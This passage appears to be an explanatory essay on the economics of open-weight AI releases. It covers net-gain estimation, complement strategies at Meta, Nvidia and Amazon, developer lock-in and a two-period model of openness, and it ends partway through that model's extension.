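# What firms and states gain from releasing frontier AI weights openly, and how to estimate it

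## What is being valued, and against what alternative

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, which McGraw Hill's *Why AI’s Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI* likens to millions or billions of adjustable dials that guide the model's responses. Users can also train the model further to make a derivative model. Publishing weights for download is called open release. Several labs, the firms that train these models, openly release some of their best models, and China's government helps fund labs that do. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can train the safeguards out of a model, so some people would like certain labs to stop. One way to get a lab to stop is to pay it, and the payer would need to know how much the lab gains from open release.

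Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's products or its API, a paid connection that lets software send requests to a model on someone else's machines. The models behind ChatGPT are closed, though OpenAI also publishes a separate open family, gpt-oss. Sellers of API access usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists that Chinese model's prices as $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received.

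Developers, the people and firms that build products on a lab's model, often reach open models through an API too. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights) and is impractical to run locally, according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*. A developer who wants such a model will usually go to a host, a firm that runs it on its own machines and sells access. Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Together AI and other hosts offered Muse Spark Open on the day its weights came out, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The lab can also be a host. Alibaba gives away weights of its Qwen models and charges for running them (Xu, Wang and colleagues, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, 2026). A lab that releases weights can therefore still earn from the model, but it is no longer the only seller.

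Open source requires more than open weights. The Open Source Initiative's definition, reproduced in Foster's *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. None of sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the definition asks for. Licences also differ. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open has limited commercial terms under which "many developers" pay nothing, so presumably some pay. All of these count as open release because the weights are public, but a lab that reserves commercial rights gives up less by publishing them.

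In early December 2026, the strongest open model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France also publish weights. American companies that do so include Meta, Nvidia and, since 1 December, Amazon, whose model is named Ergo. The strongest models overall are closed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 368 on an index of general capability, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 and Ergo at 323. Closed models had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier and Ergo's 177 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, finds that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

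Open models may be further behind than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Figures from Amazon (2026) are consistent with this. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Claude Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on DeepSWE, a public coding test, but loses by 58.6 to 85.3 on coding tasks that Amazon kept out of its training data. The lag affects the value of open release because a lab some months behind could not charge as much as the leaders even if it kept its model closed.

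### Net gain

An offer to hold weights back fails if it is below the lab's minimum acceptable payment, the smallest sum for which the lab would forgo open release. That sum depends on the lab's net gain: what open release is worth to it, minus what its best alternative would be worth. Both sides of the subtraction arrive over several years, so the net gain is a discounted sum:

$$N = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \frac{O_t - A_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

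Here O_t is the value the lab gets in year t if it publishes, and A_t is the value under the best alternative. T is the last year in which the choice makes a difference, and r is the yearly rate at which the lab discounts later benefits. If the figures include everything the lab cares about, and the deal itself adds no costs or risks, then N is also the minimum acceptable payment in today's money.

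Discounting future income can shrink the gain from releasing weights or turn it into a loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing costs a lab 10 in lost API income this year and brings in 8 in each of the next two years. At a discount rate of 10%, the net gain is −10 + 7.3 + 6.6, or about 4. At 40%, which a start-up short of cash might well use, it is −10 + 5.7 + 4.1, slightly below zero, and the lab would keep the model closed without being paid to do so.

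A state can use the same formula, but much of what it hopes for, such as cheaper AI for its industries and standing abroad, has no market price, so someone has to estimate its value. The state's net gain is also separate from the lab's, since a sum that would satisfy Moonshot's investors might not matter to officials in Beijing.

Leaving a finished model unused is seldom a lab's best alternative. The realistic ones are these:

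- Selling the model by API only. Alibaba did this in November 2026 with Qwen4-Max, at $1.50 per million input tokens, although it had published the weights of earlier Qwen flagships, as Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports.
- Delaying the release. Moonshot sold Kimi K3.1 Pro by API from 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, which gave it twelve days as the only seller. The delay can be much longer, and RedMonk finds that American labs often take a hundred days or more.
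- Releasing a weaker model. In August 2026, while Muse Spark itself was still closed, Meta announced open weights for Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion parameters that runs on a single consumer graphics card, according to Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*.
- Publishing papers without weights. The lab gets credit from other researchers for its methods, and outsiders get nothing they can run. OpenAI described GPT-2 in a paper in February 2019 and held back the full model for nine months.

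Labs also combine them, as OpenAI does by selling its flagships through an API and giving away gpt-oss. The formula should use the most valuable alternative that the deal would still permit. A payer who wants the weights withheld permanently rules out delayed release, which may lower A and raise the price. The payer should be able to pay less if they would accept a year's delay or don't object to a small open model.

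Suppose a new model would earn its lab 100 over its life if kept closed. If the lab publishes the weights, competition from other hosts reduces its own service revenue to 70, but wider adoption is worth another 50 to it, for example through easier hiring and sales of its other products. Open release is then worth 120 in total, a net gain of 20 over keeping the model closed. The lab would refuse an offer of 15 to keep the weights closed but accept 25. If the payer would tolerate a delayed release, and the lab could make 112 that way, the net gain from immediate release falls to 8.

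The example also shows why the net gain is hard to estimate. It is a small difference between two large numbers, so if the closed model would have earned 90 instead of 100, the net gain rises by half, from 20 to 30. Closed income is also hard to predict, because it depends on what everyone else does. A lab that closed a mid-ranking model in December 2026 would have to compete with Ergo. Customers can download Ergo and run it themselves, or pay $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens (Fried, 2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*).

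### Four errors

The most common mistake is to treat the gross gain as the net gain. Xu and colleagues cite a count by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models. This is evidence of heavy use, but it doesn't show how much better off Alibaba is than it would have been with a good API and a few small open models. People make a similar mistake with training costs. Once a model exists, the lab has spent the money whether or not it publishes, so the cost appears in both O and A and cancels out. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, as saying of open models in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," though Amazon gave away Ergo a year later. Training costs matter only for models that the lab has yet to train, and might not train if it couldn't publish them.

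Adoption, revenue and company valuation are mostly one gain at three stages. Developers adopt a model, some of them later pay the lab for services, and investors who expect those payments value the lab more highly. Adding the three together counts the same money up to three times. In the example above, the 50 from adoption must exclude any service fees already in the 70. If investors foresaw everything correctly and had expected the lab to stay closed, news of the release would raise its valuation by 20, and that 20 would be the whole net gain.

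A rival's loss is a gain to the releaser only to the extent that some of it comes back by a route one can name, such as customers who switch to the releaser's services or cheaper AI for its own products. Meta, which makes its money from advertising, has reasons of the second kind. When an open model forces a closed lab to cut its prices, much of what the lab loses goes to its customers. DeepSeek published an impressive model at Christmas 2024, and 33 days later the chipmaker Nvidia temporarily lost over half a trillion dollars of market value, as RedMonk recounts. That loss, which people still cite to show what open release can do, reflected investors' lower forecast of Nvidia's profits and put no money in DeepSeek's accounts. A state that regards the rival's country as an adversary is a partial exception, since it may value the loss for its own sake.

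The last error is to value open models in general when the lab is deciding whether to release one more. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open models handled 63% of enterprise token use on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. That much cheap AI is surely worth a great deal to someone, but most of those users would have had another open model to turn to if Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3.1 Pro. From December they would also have had Ergo, which is 14 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index.

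The error can also be an underestimate. Suppose three nearly interchangeable open models, each from a different lab, are together worth 90 to a state. Losing one might reduce that value by only 5, because the state could use the other two, but losing all three would reduce it by 90. Someone who estimates the loss from one lab stopping its releases and multiplies by three would therefore value the three models at 15 instead of 90.

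### Kinds of evidence

No lab publishes its own estimate of N, so outsiders have to infer it. The easiest evidence to find is labs' own statements. Amazon writes that customers told it open weights put them in control of their AI. Meta writes that it wants everyone to have access to the best models. These statements help to identify how a lab expects to benefit, but they contain no amounts, and labs write them for customers and politicians. Fried adds a reason that Amazon's announcement doesn't emphasize, which is that Amazon can give the model away and still make money running it. A firm can also support openness in general while keeping its own best models closed. By the end of the week in July 2026 when the White House floated a ban on Chinese models, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models. According to RedMonk, they included Google and OpenAI, whose flagship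 models are closed.

Labs' choices are better evidence, because a wrong one costs them money. Revealed preference means inferring what something is worth to someone from what they give up for it. A lab that releases a model's weights when it could have sold the model only through an API must expect a net gain, but the size of that gain is much harder to see. In the invented example, the lab's service income falls from 100 to 70, so an observer who knew this could conclude that wider adoption is worth at least 30 to it. The observer couldn't see that the true figure is 50, which makes the net gain 20. A change of policy is more informative. Alibaba's decision to close Qwen4-Max suggests that its net gain from opening a flagship had been near zero and fell below it, unless it acted for some reason other than profit, such as official pressure or a worry about misuse. The cleanest test would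 be a real offer, because a lab that turns down a credible sum shows that its minimum acceptable payment is higher.

Share prices at least allow an estimate in money. An event study takes the return on a firm's shares around the day of the news, subtracts the return that the market's general movement would predict, and multiplies the remainder by the firm's market value. In principle, the result is investors' estimate of the net gain through every channel at once, with no double counting. In practice, the large releasers are so large that ordinary share price movements hide the effect. If a firm is worth $2 trillion and its shares commonly move by 1% in a day for no clear reason, a release worth $1 billion is lost in $20 billion of noise. The method also measures only the effect of unexpected news, and Moonshot had announced the date for Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in advance. Other news on the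 same day can also affect the result. Amazon presented a new chip system alongside Ergo, so a jump in its shares that day could have come from either. Even the famous fall in Nvidia's shares came a week after DeepSeek had published R1 and a month after it had published an earlier model. DeepSeek itself had no listed shares to study.

Another method is to compare the revenue or valuation of a lab that publishes its weights with that of a similar lab that doesn't. This can show what a lab without open weights might earn, the figure usually missing from the subtraction. But labs choose whether to publish, and those that are behind have the most reason to. Kimi K3.1 Pro sells at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison. Some of that discount may come from competition among hosts and some from buyers' preference for Anthropic's model, and it isn't possible to separate the two from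 the price alone. Following one lab through a change of policy avoids part of the problem, but the market also changes during that time.

Statistical models are meant to correct for such differences. The analyst collects many decisions to open or close a model, along with facts about each lab and its competitors, and estimates the value of openness that best explains those decisions. This method gives a number with a margin of error, which none of the others reliably does, but there is little data. RedMonk tracks 96 models, about half of them open to some degree, but many come from the same few labs, so they represent far fewer than 96 independent decisions. An average over past releases may also be a poor estimate for the next one.

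Formal economic models contain no data of this kind, but they show which facts an estimate would have to get right. Xu and colleagues model a lab that sets a fee and a degree of openness, a developer that adapts the lab's model for its own users, and a rival lab that arrives in a second period. Openness encourages use of the first lab's model by making it easier to adapt, but it also makes the rival's model easier to adopt. The developer also gains experience with the first model, which gives it a reason to stay. If that experience matters little, the lab does best to be fully open, charge a high fee and let the developer leave. If it matters somewhat more, the lab restricts openness to keep the developer. If it matters a great deal, the lab cuts its fee and opens up again, though not fully, because experience is now the main reason the developer stays.

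Whether more openness produces a gain or a loss can therefore depend on how hard it is for developers to carry their experience to another model. The lab also changes its fee when it changes its openness, so A has to be the income from a closed model at the price the lab would then choose, rather than at today's price. In the paper's model, openness covers documentation and tools as well as weights, and the results are conditions without dollar amounts.

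## How free models help firms that earn their money elsewhere

Meta earns its money from advertising, Nvidia from chips, and Amazon from retail and cloud computing, yet all three give away the weights of AI models. The usual explanation is that the models are complements to what these firms sell. Two products are complements if demand for one rises when the other gets cheaper. Joel Spolsky, who ran a software company, used this idea in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002) to explain why large firms funded free software. People who write about open-weight models still use his slogan, "commoditize your complements".

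Spolsky's argument starts with customers who need two products together, such as a computer and an operating system. They care about the total price, so when computers get cheaper, more people buy one, and each of them needs an operating system. The firm that makes the operating system can then sell more copies, raise its price, or both. It therefore wants computers to be as cheap as possible, which happens when many firms sell interchangeable machines and competition drives the price down to little more than the cost of making them. Microsoft helped bring this about by deliberately not selling IBM an exclusive licence for its operating system, so other firms that built IBM-compatible computers could buy it too. The computer makers' profit margins shrank, and Microsoft's sales grew with the market.

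Publishing weights has a similar effect on AI services. Once several hosts run the same model, none of them can charge much more than the cost of running it. The lab that published the weights also loses that margin, but accepts the loss because it expects to earn more from whatever people use alongside the model.

A release can raise such a firm's profit in three ways. Its own AI gets cheaper, customers buy more of its main product, and it depends less on a rival for AI. The gain in one year, before costs, is roughly

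$$G = X\,\Delta c + m\,\Delta Q + L\,\Delta q$$

Here X is the amount of AI the firm itself uses, Δc is how much the release cuts the cost of each unit, m is the profit on each unit of the main product, and ΔQ is the number of extra units sold. L is what the firm would lose if a supplier cut it off or exploited it, and Δq is how much the release reduces the yearly chance of that happening. Each change is measured against the firm's best alternative, so a fall in AI prices that would have happened anyway doesn't count.

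To measure how much the firm saves on its own AI, an analyst needs to know what it spends on running models and which improvements came from outsiders. The firm's own engineers, at least, can measure the effect of an improvement by timing a model before and after they adopt it. As an indication of scale, the software that Meta published with Muse Spark Open makes the model run 3% faster overall on AMD's MI350 chips. If outsiders contributed an improvement of that size to a firm that spends $10 billion a year running models, the firm would save close to $300 million a year.

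An analyst can easily overstate the extra demand that a release creates. Suppose customers spend $1 billion a year running a new open model on one cloud firm's machines, but would have spent $800 million of it there anyway on other models. At a 30% profit margin, the release adds $60 million a year to the firm's profit, while counting all spending on the new model would give $300 million. The analyst therefore needs to know what customers ran before and where they ran it.

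Independence from a supplier is like insurance, in that it makes no difference in most years. Contract terms, the supplier's past behaviour and the cost of switching all help to estimate its value. Meta faced such a loss in 2021, when Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users. Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. If publishing a model reduced the yearly chance of a loss that large by one percentage point, that protection would be worth $100 million a year.

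Spolsky's examples also show where the argument fails. Microsoft built the first Xbox from standard PC parts and expected their prices to keep falling, but competition had already pushed them about as low as they would go. A lab that publishes a model when several good open ones exist has the same problem, because AI is already cheap. Users also consider the trouble of switching, which is why a free rival to Microsoft Office won few of them. And a firm can lower the price of the wrong product. Sun Microsystems sold computers but promoted Java, which let the same program run on any company's machines.

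### Meta's case for Llama

Meta has explained its reasons at greater length than other firms. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter defending open release. He wrote that Meta must always have access to the best technology and must not get locked into a competitor's closed system, as it had with Apple's phones. He expected Llama to become an industry standard, as the open operating system Linux had. He argued that publishing Llama would not undercut Meta's revenue, because its business didn't depend on selling access to models. He also pointed to the Open Compute Project, through which Meta publishes its designs for servers and data centres. Suppliers standardized on those designs, which he said had saved Meta billions of dollars.

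Avoiding a closed supplier is a better reason for training a model than for publishing one. Once Meta had a good model of its own, it could do without OpenAI's, whether or not outsiders could download Llama. Publishing Llama makes Meta more independent only if a private version would have fallen behind, as Zuckerberg thought it would. Later in 2024, he told investors that openness improved Meta's products, compared with being "on an island" with a model that nobody else was standardizing around, according to *Meta has revenue sharing agreements with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* (2025).

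Openness might also protect Meta by weakening its rivals. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, thought Zuckerberg was giving away the core technology to stop one or two companies from controlling all access to AI. Gwern's *Laws of Tech* describes the general strategy, in which a firm dominates one layer of an industry and encourages so much competition in a neighbouring layer that no monopoly can form there. Spolsky had applied similar reasoning to Netscape, which published its web browser's code even though Microsoft's browser was already free. With a browser monopoly, Microsoft could have made people pay in some other way, such as through a higher price for Windows, though Spolsky admitted that Netscape's managers may not have thought of this.

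The comparison with server designs is weaker. Meta buys servers, so it pays less when suppliers build to its design in volume. It doesn't buy copies of Llama, though the equipment and software for running Llama can get cheaper. Wide use of Llama also adds little to Meta's advertising revenue. A law firm that adapts the model to read contracts doesn't look at more adverts on Facebook as a result. Zuckerberg expected AI-generated posts to become a new kind of content in Meta's feeds, and cheap models presumably help people make them, but Meta could supply tools for this itself with a closed model. Most of Meta's gain from cheap AI therefore has to come from lower costs and better products.

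Outside observers disagreed about whether that was enough. Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, told Goldman that Meta's openness was "the big puzzle" and hard to justify on purely economic grounds. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, thought it was a stroke of genius, partly because thousands of developers were improving Llama and had helped Meta catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One could estimate the value of that help from how many months it saved and what a month's delay would have cost Meta's products. People had downloaded Llama more than 600 million times by November 2024, but downloads don't show how much useful work developers contributed back.

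In early 2023 Meta offered the first Llama only to researchers who applied for it, but someone leaked the weights within weeks. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, recalled that demand for the leaked model surprised the company's leaders, who debated in weekly calls whether to publish the next version. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, expected an open Llama 2 to improve faster and at lower cost. Others asked how Meta would ever charge customers used to a free product, and worried about its legal position if somebody used the model for hacking. They had reason to worry, because public criticism had made Meta withdraw Galactica, an open model for scientific text, after three days, and two US senators had written to Zuckerberg to complain about Llama. After hearing all sides, Zuckerberg decided to publish Llama 2.

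The debate would probably have been shorter if the gain had been obviously large. Zuckerberg, who settled the debate, controls Meta and has long favoured open software, so the smallest payment Meta would accept to give up openness includes whatever openness is worth to him personally.

### The forecasts in Kadrey v. Meta

Meta receives a percentage of what hosts earn from running Llama, according to lawyers for a group of writers who sued the company for training Llama on pirated copies of their books. The percentage, the amounts and the names of the hosts that pay are not public. Zuckerberg had told investors that Meta should get some of the revenue if Microsoft, Amazon or Google were going to resell Llama. His remark fits the complement argument, but with the cloud firms as the main beneficiaries. They sold the computing that people needed to use Llama, and Meta had to negotiate for a share.

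Meta forecast far more revenue from generative AI than it could plausibly earn from hosting. It expected $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025, and between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). *Meta forecasts AI will rake in $460B to $1.4 trillion in revenues* (2025), a post on the law blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports that Meta had estimated more than $2 billion for 2025 by June 2024, the month before Zuckerberg's letter. The writers suing Meta in Kadrey v. Meta used the forecasts to argue that Llama was a commercial product. In their *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), they mocked Meta's milder statement that it hoped to recoup its investment one day.

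The forecasts are for revenue rather than profit, and they cover all of Meta's generative AI, including whatever it would have earned with closed models. They can still show how much a small effect would be worth. If openness accounted for 1% of the forecast revenue, Meta would take in an extra $4.6 billion to $14 billion over ten years. At 0.1%, it would take in an extra $460 million to $1.4 billion. Meta has not published any estimate of the percentage.

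### From Llama to Muse

Meta's later decisions test the case that Zuckerberg made in 2024.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Shared with approved researchers, then leaked |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Published, with limits on firms that have over 700 million monthly users |
| April and July 2024 | Llama 3 and 3.1 | Published |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Published |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Kept closed |
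| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Published |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | Published |

Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Meta had assembled at great expense after a lukewarm response to Llama. At launch, it was available only in Meta's own products, except to a few partners with API access. Fortune (2026) noted that this made it more restricted than rivals' paid models. Meta hoped to open later versions. The Next Web (2026) took the closed release as a sign that Meta no longer wanted to give its technical advances to competitors. If so, Meta now valued its lead more than the help of outside developers.

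Meta had also begun to sell access. On 9 July 2026 it renamed its Llama API the Meta Model API and rewrote the terms, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026), a record of changes to companies' policies. The new terms dropped a rule that had barred platforms with more than 700 million monthly users, so Meta was now willing to sell to the large rivals it had once tried to exclude.

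Meta's API brings in data as well as fees. The investor Tunguz calculates that a customer who sends it a billion tokens a day pays about $492,000 a year to keep its data private, or $38,000 if it shares the data with Meta. He treats the difference, $1.24 per million tokens, as the value Meta places on the data. That may be too high, because the discount also attracts customers who would never have paid the full price. When a developer runs Muse Spark Open on its own machines or through another host, Meta gets neither the data nor the API fee, though it may collect something under the licence. Zuckerberg's claim that openness didn't undercut Meta's revenue is therefore no longer quite true.

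Meta still released the weights of Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, under a licence that Willison (2026) calls clean compared with Llama's, and announced that it would open Muse Spark 1.2. Glimmer is small and presumably takes little business from the API. But Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026). Meta must have expected opening it to be worth more than the income it would lose, at least after two months or more as the model's only seller and with some commercial rights reserved.

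The reasons Zuckerberg gave had changed too. In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published the same day, he barely mentions the business case of 2024. He argues that spreading powerful AI widely prevents any company or government from gaining too much power, and that America and its allies should lead in open models. He asks the US government to ease restrictions on training data and on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Nolan suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum and reassure investors after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that openness gave it a political argument for government support.

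Political support could save Meta money if it led to looser rules on training data. Meta had set aside $200 million for licensing data before it turned to pirated books, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, so looser rules might save it a similar amount. The gain from openness would be only the part of those savings that Meta couldn't have won through ordinary lobbying.

Meanwhile, other labs' releases had taken over much of what Llama once did for Meta. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman in 2024 that more than 90% of the open models then in use were based on Llama. By October 2026, Meta could have used Kimi K3 if it had no good model of its own, despite the political risk of relying on a Chinese lab. Many open models also share tools that outsiders maintain, such as vLLM and llama.cpp. Muse Spark Open runs on these tools, and Meta can use the outsiders'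 improvements for its closed models too. Another open release therefore adds less to Meta's independence, and saves it less money, than Llama 2 did.

Safety doesn't explain the sequence well. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. Yet the version Meta published in October 2026 was more advanced than the one it kept closed in April. Meta gave the published version extra safety training and judged that it met its thresholds for release. In his essay, Zuckerberg also gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria. Those steps may have made Meta more comfortable with publishing, but he now argues that the most dangerous course is for leading labs to keep powerful models to themselves. Meta still keeps another model, Muse Wonder, closed.

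The decisions suggest that Meta's net gain from publishing a flagship was slightly negative in April and positive by October. If the complement effect had been worth tens of billions of dollars to Meta, a new API and a few months' technical lead would hardly have outweighed it. But Meta may only have meant to delay, as its statements in April implied, and a lab can delay a release that it values highly. It would probably take more to stop Meta from publishing now, because Zuckerberg has publicly promised to support open models and would lose credibility by going back on that.

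### Chips and cloud computing

The complement argument applies better to firms that sell computing than to Meta, because people need computing to run a free model. Nvidia, which publishes the open Nemotron models, sells chips to both open and closed labs. It therefore gains when lower prices lead people to use more AI, but not when a customer switches from a closed model to an open one that needs the same amount of computing.

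How much Nvidia gains depends on why AI got cheaper. If hosts cut their prices because competition increased, each task takes as much chip time as before, so Nvidia sells more chips if use grows. If the price fell because a new model needs less computing, Nvidia could lose. Suppose customers run 100 tasks that each take an hour of chip time, and a new model halves that time. The same tasks now take 50 hours, and Nvidia is better off only if customers run more than 200 tasks.

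Open models can also make chips more interchangeable. Spolsky observed in Joel on Software that software can easily make hardware interchangeable, but hardware makers find it very hard to do the same to software. Meta and its partners optimized Muse Spark Open for chips from AMD, Apple and Intel as well as Nvidia. The more easily customers can move a popular model between chips, the less Nvidia can charge. Nvidia can publish its own models to make sure that some good ones run best on its hardware.

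Amazon's cloud business earns money when customers run Ergo there, but they can also run it elsewhere, so Amazon gets only part of the extra demand. Ergo may help Amazon more by reducing what it pays to suppliers. Amazon designs its own AI chips, and it doesn't need Nvidia's for tasks that run on them. If a cloud customer uses Ergo instead of Claude, Amazon also has no fee to share with Anthropic. But Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and that stake will lose value if Ergo takes many of Claude's customers.

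Much of Microsoft's benefit from open models comes from those that others publish. It has released the small Phi models, but its cloud also offers Muse Spark Open, which Meta paid to train. Cheap models from any source bring customers to Microsoft's machines, so most of that benefit appears in both O (the value of publishing) and A (the value of the best alternative) and cancels out of the net gain. The same applies to Amazon and, to a lesser degree, Nvidia. Any one of these firms might therefore lose fairly little by ending its own releases, as long as the others continued.

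### Two falls in share prices

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, losing about $590 billion of market value. They rose about 9% the next day. In July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, shares in two other Chinese labs that publish weights reportedly fell, Z.ai's by 30% and MiniMax's by 16%.

Nvidia's investors had learned that DeepSeek needed surprisingly little computing to train its models and that anyone could download them. A fear that labs would buy fewer chips is a reaction to the low computing needs, which DeepSeek could have demonstrated through an API and a paper without publishing any weights. If anything, the open release helped chip sales, because it let many more hosts run the model.

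Although Z.ai and MiniMax compete directly with Moonshot, their losses aren't a reliable measure of what it gained by releasing Kimi K3's weights. A better model takes customers from rivals even when it is closed, so some of the losses would have happened anyway. Publishing the weights may even have reduced them, since Z.ai and MiniMax could study Kimi K3 and build on it. To the extent that free weights did hurt the two firms by forcing prices down, Moonshot had to accept the lower prices too.

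By contrast, Meta's shares rose 6% on 8 April 2026, when it launched its closed model, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). Investors learned on the same day that Meta's expensive new lab had produced a model at all, so the rise does not show that they preferred closed weights.

A better test would use a day when a listed firm unexpectedly announces that it will release the weights of a model it already sells, so that the model's abilities are already known. Meta's announcement on 10 August 2026 that it planned to open Muse Spark 1.2 nearly met these conditions, but Meta also launched Muse Glimmer that day.

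## Developer adoption, goodwill and lock-in

A lab such as Moonshot gains less from cheap AI because it has no advertising or chip business. It can still hope that developers who start with its free weights will stay and eventually pay for something. Many developers will try a free model, and some will then adapt it to their own data, write tests and tools around it, and learn where it makes mistakes. If a rival later publishes a better model, they have to redo part of that work to switch.

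A developer is locked in when they would prefer another model but switching isn't worth the expense and effort. Goodwill is a developer's willingness to try the lab's next release, perhaps because earlier ones worked well or had a generous licence. A developer with plenty of goodwill towards Qwen can still leave within a day if the new version disappoints.

Anyone paying a lab to stop releasing weights would have to treat lock-in and goodwill differently. Lock-in from past releases survives when the lab stops. Developers who depend on Qwen, for example, might also buy access to a closed Qwen model. The lab could earn that income with or without another open release, so it isn't part of the net gain from releasing. Only the extra lock-in from the next release counts. Goodwill probably fades once the releases stop, and the lab would want compensation for losing it.

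Open weights also limit what a lab can earn from lock-in. The owner of a closed model can raise its price or withdraw it, but a developer who has downloaded open weights can usually keep running them without paying the lab. The lab can charge only for services or a later version. The firms that signed the July 2026 letter against restrictions on open models argued that open weights help customers avoid lock-in, as Xu and colleagues note.

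### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

The two-period model by Xu and colleagues, outlined earlier, shows how open a lab should be if it wants to keep a developer. In period 1, only that lab's AI model is available. The lab chooses a fee per unit of use, w_1, which is either high (w_H) or low (w_L), and a degree of openness, η_1, between zero and some maximum. The developer then chooses how much effort, Q_1, to put into adapting the AI model for an application. Better adaptation attracts more use, which is scaled to equal Q_1. In period 2, a rival lab offers an equally capable AI model at the low fee, and the developer chooses between the two.

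The developer earns θ from each unit of use and pays w_1 of it to the lab. Adapting the model costs

$$C_1 = \frac{cQ_1^2}{1+\eta_1}$$

where c sets the general level of cost. Openness reduces the cost because the developer can inspect the model and use published tools. The developer's most profitable effort is

$$Q_1 = \frac{(1+\eta_1)(\theta-w_1)}{2c}$$

so a more open model or a lower fee leads to more use. In period 2, the cost depends on whether the developer stays or switches:

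$$C_{\text{stay}} = \frac{cQ_2^2}{(1+kQ_1)(1+\eta_2)}, \qquad C_{\text{switch}} = \frac{cQ_2^2}{(1+\eta_1)(1+\eta_R)}$$

Here η_2 and η_R are the openness of the first lab's model and the rival's in period 2. The developer's experience with the first model makes it easier to stay with that lab, and k measures how much each unit of past use helps. The first lab's earlier openness makes switching easier, because the code and tools it published also help people adapt the rival's model.

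There is no third period to worry about, so both labs open fully in period 2, and the first lab has to match the rival's low fee to have any chance of keeping the developer. The developer then stays if

$$kQ_1 \ge \eta_1$$

In other words, its private experience must be worth at least as much to it as the knowledge that the lab has made public.

As long as the developer's later choice doesn't change, more openness always brings the lab more income, because use grows. It does harm only when it tips the developer into leaving. The lab therefore has three strategies worth comparing:

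- Harvest: open fully, charge the high fee, and let the developer leave in period 2.
- Defend: charge the high fee, but restrict openness just enough to keep the developer.
- Dominate: charge the low fee, so that the developer uses the model heavily and gains a lot of experience. The lab can then be more open than under Defend and still keep the developer.

The table applies the formulas to one of the paper's numerical examples, in which θ is 5, c is 1, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and maximum openness is 1.5. The last column gives the most the lab could earn with zero openness in period 1.

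| k | Best strategy | Fee in period 1 | Openness in period 1 | Income over both periods | Income with zero openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 7.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 9.0 | 6.8 |

When k is 0.10, the lab could keep the developer only by cutting openness to 0.14. That would reduce its total income to 6.8, so it earns more by taking the money in period 1. Once k passes about 0.19, the lab earns more by keeping the developer, so it cuts openness sharply. Above about 0.24, the lab earns more with Dominate, and openness rises again.

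The gain from openness in this example is 1.5, 1.3 and 2.2 in the three rows, or between a fifth and a third of what the lab would earn without it. Real labs probably gain less from this source, because real developers can avoid the lab's fee by running open weights themselves or using another host, while the developer in the example pays the fee however open the AI model is. This difference matters most for Harvest, which depends on a high fee. A lab could also get part of the gain by publishing documentation and tools without the weights.

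Moonshot's licences show how hard it is to recognize these strategies in practice. RedMonk notes that Kimi K3 has a more restrictive licence than K2. This could be a move from Harvest to Defend, but Moonshot may simply have wanted to stop other hosts from taking its API income, a motive that the model of these strategies doesn't include.

### Experience that developers can take with them

The results change if experience with one model also helps with another. In an extension of the model, p measures how much each unit of past use helps the developer adapt the rival's model, and p is never larger than k. The developer now stays only if

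$$1+kQ_1 \ge (1+pQ_1)(1+\eta_1)$$

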